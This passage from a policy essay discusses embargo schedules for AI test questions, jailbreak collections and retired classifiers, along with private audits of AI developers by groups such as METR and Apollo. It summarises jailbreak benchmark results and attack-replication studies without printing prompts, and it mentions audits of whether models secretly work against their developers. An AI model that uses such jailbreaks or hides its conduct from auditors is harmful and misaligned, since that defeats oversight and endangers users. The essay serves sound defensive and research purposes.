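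The companies objected to the cost of replacing published questions, which they could not safely reuse. The College Board, which sponsors the SAT, had planned to stop offering nine of its 14 achievement tests in New York, according to JTA, a Jewish news agency. Jewish school groups supported a measure to protect tests like these, and Governor Mario Cuomo signed it. The board sued in 1990, after a judge had ruled against the disclosure law in another case. It argued that keeping some exams confidential would let it offer more test dates and bring back exams that were too expensive to disclose, including one for Spanish-speaking students (Education Week). FairTest's director called the lawsuit a sign of the test makers' "contempt for public accountability".

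The law survived with exceptions. The current version, on the New York State Senate website, requires the makers of the medical school admission test to file only one set of questions every four years. From the beginning, the law also exempted *equating questions*, which companies repeat in ungraded sections of different exams to check that a score means the same thing each time.

Anyone who publishes used AI tests would face similar costs. A large company could afford 200 new questions a year, but a volunteer group testing models in a small language might not, and would then have to reuse old questions or stop testing. A few unpublished questions could serve as equating questions, linking one year's scores to the next. The hospital group divides its questions at random, so it would not need equating questions until it had used all 600 and had to write more.

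### Could private auditors do the job?

Developers can invite a few outsiders to inspect secret material and report what they find. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see that information and give the public their evidence and conclusions.

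Anthropic has given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to what its own employees have. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks on one assessment, held about 15 interviews, and used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR accepted no payment, although Anthropic let it use the models for free.

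In August, Anthropic claimed publicly that AI had sped up its research substantially, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR noticed that an unpublished version of the report was less certain, which readers of Anthropic's public documents could not have seen. The unpublished version's main estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a speed-up of more than two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the unpublished version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

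METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative from the public version. Anthropic's reason was that this evidence could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, reveal that Anthropic had made cuts, and list the important evidence it could not discuss. But readers can't check whether METR interpreted the missing evidence correctly, and METR itself thought that much of it could be read in several ways.

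OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms:

| Group | What it examines at OpenAI | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| **Apollo Research** | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports. OpenAI may ask for cuts to confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
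| **METR** | Misbehaviour in one large training run, and probably the systems that monitor models | Its findings, subject to cuts and delays |
| **Transluce** | OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception | Findings on released models only, subject to cuts |
| **Goodfire** | What happens inside models during training | Some findings as the work proceeds, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

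Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can reveal the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits essential to the arrangement.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI wants time to fix what the assessors find before they publish it. This delays publication of the findings rather than the tests. The delay is reasonable for a weakness that attackers could exploit, but there is less reason to delay news of a wrong answer key, because people may be relying on the scores in the meantime.

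In early December 2026, Transluce staff were due to begin six weeks of reading OpenAI's private alignment tests and the records of earlier runs, to see how well the tests catch bad behaviour. They could discover that a test is easy to pass or that its grader makes mistakes. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete report, while the public version must leave out any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI also approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides on requests for more access.

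### How much can they see?

The first disputes were about access rather than publication. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She thought conversations with staff mattered because "they tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

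By early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, had publicly complained that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, head of research at OpenAI, said this mischaracterised the initial access the company had intended and that discussions were continuing (Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). The pilot is too new to judge by its results, but the dispute illustrates a weakness of private audits: the audited company can narrow them after they have been announced. A company cannot restrict a published test in this way for people who have already downloaded it.

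FrontierMath shows that a private review can find many errors, so a test's owner can correct them without publishing the questions. But the owner has to want a thorough review and pay for it. METR and Apollo mainly study how dangerous models are and how well companies control them, and checking an answer key is duller work. Reviewing a hospital's drug questions also requires pharmacists rather than experts on deceptive AI.

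That kind of audit could be fairly cheap. The owner of a secret test with 2,500 questions could have independent specialists recheck 100 of them, chosen at random, and publish the error rate. If they found 20 errors, the true rate would probably be between 12% and 28%, which is precise enough to warn anyone who relies on the scores. But the specialists might miss errors, as FrontierMath's first reviewers apparently did, and nobody else could tell while the questions stayed secret. If the owner had also promised to publish the questions on a fixed date, outsiders could eventually check the specialists' work, and the specialists would know that while doing it.

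## How would an expiring embargo be set and enforced?

An expiring embargo needs a starting event that nobody can dispute, an end date, a limit on extensions, and someone other than the owner with the power to publish. The hardest case is an artifact that is still dangerous on the end date, when the owner could release a trimmed version and state how much it has withheld. Publishing everything automatically is risky. In May 2026, an automatic timer at Google released working attack code for an unpatched browser flaw.

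### What starts the clock

| The clock starts when | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **The maker finishes the artifact** | Material that goes out of date by itself (Snort's 30 days run this way) | The developer may not have heard of the problem |
| **The developer receives it** | Jailbreaks that one company can repair | Time may run out before the repair |
| **The repair goes out** | Flaws in software that users update | The clock never starts if nobody makes a repair |
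| **The artifact retires** | Classifiers and test sets | The owner decides when to retire it |

Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome and Edge, makes security bugs public about 14 weeks after a fix enters its code, according to its *Chrome Security FAQ*. The wait gives most users time to receive the fix and the makers of other products that share the code time to ship it. Those makers can apply to see the bugs early, but antivirus companies cannot.

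An embargo whose countdown starts when a flaw is patched puts no pressure on a developer that never patches it. By November 2026, Anthropic knew of patches for only about 12% of the flaws it had reported to open-source projects. If its embargo had worked this way, the rest would have had no publication date.

For jailbreaks, it is better to count the embargo from the day the finder sends the report. Shen and colleagues warned five organisations, and only one had replied by the time they submitted their paper. If an embargo had been counted from the reply, the other four could have held up publication by not replying.

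### A date or an event?

An embargo that ends when a specified event occurs can track the danger more closely than one that ends on a fixed date. In its notes for Chrome 152, Google (2026) says it may restrict details of a bug until most users have the fix. It keeps them restricted for longer if the bug is in a shared library and other projects that depend on the library have not fixed the bug.

MLCommons plans to retire prompts from its AILuminate safety test in a similar way. It intends to measure how well each prompt still distinguishes safer models from less safe ones, using statistical methods developed for exams such as the SAT (MLCommons, 2026). If nearly every model passes a prompt, for example, the prompt is no longer useful and a reserve can replace it. This makes more sense than replacing prompts every January whether or not they still work. However, MLCommons has not promised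 to publish the retired prompts.

An embargo that ends only when a specified event happens may never end, and the owner of the material often decides whether the event has happened. The schedule can instead set the release for when the event happens or a fixed last date, whichever comes first.

### Extensions and early release

An outside holder should decide each request for an extension, grant at most one, and publish the decision and the reason for it. A developer has a good reason for more time if it shows that a fix is being tested, but not if it says it is still investigating. Project Zero, which records its exceptions publicly, has made only five in 12 years.

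If a jailbreak works on several companies' chatbots, all of them should hear about it on the same day. Otherwise, the company that hears last will have a fair claim to an extension.

A leak should end the embargo only for what leaked. If somebody posts 20 of the university team's 300 prompts, the team can publish those 20 and keep the other 280 secret. It should first check that the posted prompts are real, or anyone could break the embargo by posting fakes.

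Ongoing attacks are a weaker reason to publish a jailbreak early than to publish a software flaw early. People can stop using a photo viewer once they learn it is under attack, but they usually can't do anything about criminals jailbreaking a chatbot. The holder should warn every affected developer immediately and keep the planned publication date.

### What never comes out

Some parts should stay secret when the embargo ends, such as a chatbot's harmful replies, working instructions for weapons, and the threshold of a classifier still in use. The holder should list these exceptions when the embargo begins and say how large they are. Otherwise, the holder could add embarrassing items to the list later.

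Withholding only an attack's code gains little time. In *CIPHER*, Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rebuild 11 published attacks on image generators, including four using only the text of the original papers.

There is a case for never publishing test questions. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, argue that the questions, answers and marking rules should stay private, while the test's purpose and the evidence that it works should be public. They cite NIST, the US standards agency, which often keeps its face-recognition test data secret even after an evaluation ends. Permanent secrecy suits a test that is expensive to replace. But published evidence that a test works might not have exposed FrontierMath's faulty problems, which reviewers found by checking problems one at a time.

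### MLCommons: a careful release with no end date

The most carefully reasoned alternative to an expiring embargo is the release plan for MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0, from October 2026. Maple and colleagues chose 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories, from AILuminate's public practice set. They put each request to eight open-weight models, first as written and then disguised with known jailbreaks. They left one of the 12 jailbreaks out of the results because of a problem with their automatic judge.

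The judge scored each reply on whether it treated the harm as acceptable and whether it gave usable help. For most categories, a top score on either measure made the reply unsafe. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% without jailbreaks to 18.65% with them. The increase was largest for requests that the models usually refuse. The share rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crime and from 3.65% to 17.85% for weapons that can kill many people.

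MLCommons publishes some of the benchmark and keeps the rest for auditors and researchers whom it authorises:

| | Public | For authorised reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacks** | Broad categories, with average success rates | Names of the attacks, full prompts, templates and code |
| **Judge** | Steps, scoring rules and error rates | The models it uses, their instructions and thresholds |
| **Results** | A grade for each model; results for each harm averaged over all models | Each model's results for each harm and kind of attack |

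In one of the reviews so far, an MLCommons member organisation examined the attack code. A reviewer with no ties to MLCommons would be more convincing.

Maple and colleagues treated every decision to publish as irreversible, because nobody can take back published results. They therefore judged each category by its worst realistic harm, whereas the timing formula described earlier uses average harm. They considered how severe, widespread and reversible the harm could be, and whether the content had any lawful use. They also considered how skilled the likely attackers were, and whether those attackers lacked mainly information or mainly materials.

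Weapons did badly on this test because the worst outcome is catastrophic and the need for specialised knowledge is a large part of what stops people. MLCommons expects never to publish weapons results in more detail than an average across all models, which doesn't show an attacker which model is weakest. Child sexual exploitation also received close scrutiny because it is the only category with no lawful use. But child-safety experts advised that results for each model would help organisations that respond to abuse, so MLCommons expects to publish them in a later version.

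It will do so only when it can give margins of error, which version 1.0 can't. When MLCommons compared the judge with human labels, the judge missed 16.4% of unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. These rates cannot hold for the whole benchmark, because the judge would then have flagged 37.9% of replies even if all were safe, and it flagged only 18.65%. Perhaps the labelled replies were unusually hard to judge. Outsiders could check this if they had the replies and the judge.

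MLCommons has set no date for releasing the withheld material, and a date would suit the attack prompts poorly. All eight models are open-weight, so the danger will fade slowly. All of the attacks came from public sources, which reduces the harm of naming them. But MLCommons chose the settings that worked best, and in FAR.AI's tests, knowing which public methods to use mattered most.

An expiry date would suit the judge better, because developers gain little by tuning their models to satisfy a judge that is no longer in use. Version 1.1 will have a new judge, so MLCommons could have promised to publish the old one six months after the change, with a sample of labelled replies about milder harms such as defamation.

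### Proving that nothing has changed

An owner that promises to publish a collection in a year could quietly remove embarrassing items first. To make this detectable, the owner can post a hash of the file when the embargo begins. The hash reveals nothing useful about the file, but anyone can recompute it when the file comes out and check that it matches.

Anthropic already does this for software flaws. On 2 November 2026 its public ledger contained 7,349 hashes, one for each flaw it had reported or planned to report. Each entry at first shows only the hash and a date. Anthropic adds a severity rating after reporting the flaw, and names the project and the type of flaw when the disclosure period ends. If it withdraws an entry, the hash stays in the ledger, marked as withdrawn.

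The dates in the ledger are weaker evidence than the hashes because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated the hash. An owner can avoid this doubt by sending its hashes to an independent archive on the first day.

The university team should hash each prompt separately. If it later publishes 260 of its 300 prompts, readers can check those 260 and count the 40 that are still secret. With a single hash for the whole spreadsheet, they could not check anything until all 300 were out. The team should also add a long random string to each prompt before hashing it. Otherwise, somebody could guess a short prompt and use the hash to confirm it.

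A hash can't prove that the collection was complete on the first day, and it can't make anyone publish it.

### Giving someone else a copy

The second university in the earlier example holds a copy in case the team refuses to publish or loses interest. It should have the team's written permission to publish on the due date. The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose could do the same for many teams. The holder should not depend on the developer for money, and its instructions should cover what to do if the team breaks up or the developer objects.

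Each extra copy of the prompts is another target for thieves. The team can reduce this risk by encrypting every prompt separately and giving the encrypted files to one organisation and the keys to another. Neither organisation can read the prompts alone. On the due date, the key holder publishes the keys to the prompts that are safe to release and keeps the rest. The team can also split each key among five people so that any three can recover it, in case someone loses their part or refuses to cooperate.

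An outside holder can also help while a test is in use. In August, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot with MLCommons, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and two other organisations. They are testing a small Gemini model on confidential benchmarks in an environment designed to protect privacy. If this works, test owners could hide their questions from the company whose model is being tested as well as from the public.

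### Encryption that opens after a long calculation

In 1996 the cryptographers Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner described a way to delay publication without relying on anyone to hold the material until its release. The owner publishes an encrypted message that anyone can open after a very long calculation.

The owner multiplies two large secret prime numbers, p and q, to get n. To unlock the message, a reader starts with 2 and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n. The final result, 2^(2^t) mod n, unlocks the message. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so a thousand computers working together are no faster than one. The owner can shorten the calculation by replacing the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

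For example, with p = 11, q = 23 and t = 10, n is 253. Starting from 2, ten squarings give 4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202 and 71. The owner can replace the exponent 1,024 with 144, its remainder after division by 220, and reach 71 much more directly. Real puzzles use numbers so large that nobody else can work out p and q.

Rivest set a puzzle like this, known as LCS35, in April 1999 for the 35th anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. Slides on MIT CSAIL's website explain that it had to last 35 years because its solution would open a time capsule. It was solved after 20 years. MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* (2019) reports that Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer, completed the roughly 80 trillion squarings in three and a half years on an ordinary computer processor. A second team, with specialised hardware and a new algorithm,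 was about to finish after two months. Rivest had underestimated how much faster each squaring would become. The replacement puzzle, available from MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* (2019), should take at least 15 years to solve.

The second team was about 21 times as fast as Fabrot. If a puzzle protected a jailbreak collection for a year against Fabrot's computer, the team's hardware could open it in about 17 days. The people with the best hardware would read the prompts first. The collection also stays locked unless somebody runs a computer for the whole period. Time-lock encryption is a poor choice for jailbreaks for these reasons, and because nobody can postpone the release if the repair is late.

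### When a timer releases an unrepaired flaw

Chromium's 14-week timer went wrong in May 2026. Lyra Rebane, an independent researcher, had privately reported a flaw in late 2022. HotHardware's *Millions of Chrome and Edge Users Exposed To Alarming Exploit* reports that attackers could use the flaw to add people's browsers to a network they controlled.

The security site HackingPassion reports that on 10 February 2026 somebody marked the bug as fixed, reopened it a few minutes later, and then changed its labels so that it could go through Google's bug bounty. According to devtake (2026), the bug's record listed it as fixed from 12 February, although no fix had been added to the code. On 20 May, about 14 weeks later, the system published the report and working attack code.

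Rebane at first assumed that Google had fixed the flaw, but the attack still worked. Rebane thought the code would be "pretty easy" to use, though harder to use on a large scale, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Publishes Exploit Code Threatening Millions of Chromium Users*. Google hid the page again, but archive sites already had copies.

The timer relied on a label that people had changed for administrative reasons. An automatic release of jailbreaks could fail in the same way if an engineer closed a report too early. It is safer to automate the reminder and have a person rerun the attacks before publication. This check is necessary even for old repairs. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model trained against new attacks can lose some of its resistance to earlier ones, so a prompt that failed in March might work again in May.

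### Three model schedules

The schedules below are illustrations for the university team's jailbreaks, the chemistry tutor's first classifier and the hospital group's drug questions.

| | 300 jailbreaks | Old classifier | 600 test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clock starts** | 1 March 2027, when the team sends them to the developer | 1 September 2027, when the last customer stops using it | 1 January 2027, 2028 and 2029, as each batch of 200 comes into use |
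| **Public at once** | Hashes, and the number of prompts for each kind of harm | Written policy, and error rates for each language | Hashes, method and ten extra sample questions |
| **Release date** | 30 May 2027 | 1 March 2028 | 30 days after each year's final results |
| **Condition** | The prompt and close variants no longer work | Having the old classifier barely helps attackers beat the new one | None |
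| **Extension** | One, to 29 June 2027 | Until the next replacement, but no later than 1 September 2029 | None |
| **Early release** | Any prompts that somebody else posts | If the weights leak | If a batch leaks, which also retires it |
| **Kept secret** | Harmful replies and weapons prompts | The threshold | Nothing |
| **Outside holder** | A second university | An independent auditor | A pharmacists' association |

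The 90-day embargo on jailbreaks is modelled on software security, where vendors fixed most flaws within Project Zero's 90-day deadline. This is only indirect evidence of how long jailbreaks take to fix. Anthropic blocked the Amazon technique in less than three weeks, but other repairs may take much longer. If similar prompts are already circulating on forums, the team should choose a shorter period.

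The 30-day extension is a guess. Project Zero's 14 extra days were enough to fix most of the flaws that remained after the first deadline, but a chatbot's developer may need longer to retrain a model. In the two weeks before release (also a guess), the second university reruns every prompt with small changes. It also tries the prompts on popular open-weight models and withholds any that would add real danger there.

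Under this condition, a developer could keep the prompts secret by never repairing the chatbot. To discourage this, the team publishes the developer's name and the number of prompts that still work, even if it can't publish the prompts themselves. FAR.AI put companies under similar pressure by publishing their scores. Nobody knows whether publishing the number would hurry a developer as much as the threat of publishing the prompts. The second university retests the remaining prompts every six months for two years, and both the interval and the period are guesses too.

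**The classifier.** The six months are a guess because we lack evidence on how well attacks carry over to a new text classifier, so the condition matters more than the date. The company could hire two groups of testers with equal skill and time to try to get past the new classifier, and give only one group the old classifier's weights. If that group succeeded more than twice as often as the other, the weights would stay secret. The limit of two is also a guess. In the earlier invented example, the success rates were 3% and 0.1%, a ratio of 30, so the company would have to wait until it next replaced the classifier and then repeat the test.

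The last date, two years after retirement, is also a guess. If the weights are still too useful to attackers to publish by then, the auditor instead publishes its own findings on wrongful blocks and missed messages. The auditor can use the threshold to produce these findings without making the threshold public.

DeepSWE showed signs of losing its value within about six months of publication. The hospital's batches of test questions should last longer because they are secret while in use, but every test sends the questions to a chatbot company. The one-year period is therefore partly a guess. It also reflects the work involved, since the group has to write 200 questions for each year of use. If nearly every chatbot gets full marks by July, the group should retire the batch early.

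The 30-day period is modeled on New York's law on admissions exams. If the hospital group finishes its 2027 results on 31 December, the first batch comes out on 30 January 2028. This release can be automatic, because drug questions don't help anyone attack a chatbot and the batch will no longer be used for scoring.

### How these schedules could still fail

An owner can get around a limit on extensions by never retiring the classifier, so that the embargo period never starts. The tutor company might keep one small customer on the old classifier for years and say the classifier had not been retired. The schedule should define retirement in advance, for example as the day the old version handles less than 1% of messages.

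A leak may go unnoticed because criminals who steal the jailbreak collection have no reason to post it. The team might then keep the collection from honest researchers for months after attackers have it. Putting a different canary string in each copy lets the team identify which copy leaked, but only if the stolen copy turns up somewhere. Logging who opens the files can help the team detect a theft, and a short embargo limits how long researchers go without a collection that attackers already have.

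A release can also come too late to attract much interest. By March 2028 the tutor company's customers will have been using a newer classifier for months, and auditors may prefer to study that one. Piet and colleagues found that old jailbreaks still have some value for training detectors. The holder can make a late release more useful by giving a few researchers access a month early, so their analysis can come out the same day.

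Finally, old material can reveal what its replacement is like. MLCommons drew AILuminate's practice and official prompts from the same pool, so the public prompts are a good guide to the hidden ones. MLCommons accepts this, and under its benchmarking policy it aims to give developers a practice test and notice before it includes their systems. The hospital group's batches have the same weakness, because a developer can train on the first 200 questions and do better on the next 200 without having seen them.

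The group could write each batch from scratch in a different style, but then it would lose the random split that lets it detect contamination. Instead, it could keep the random batches and add 50 questions each year from pharmacists who have not seen the others. A chatbot that did well on the current batch but badly on the new questions might have learned the style of the test, though the group would have to check that the new questions were not harder.
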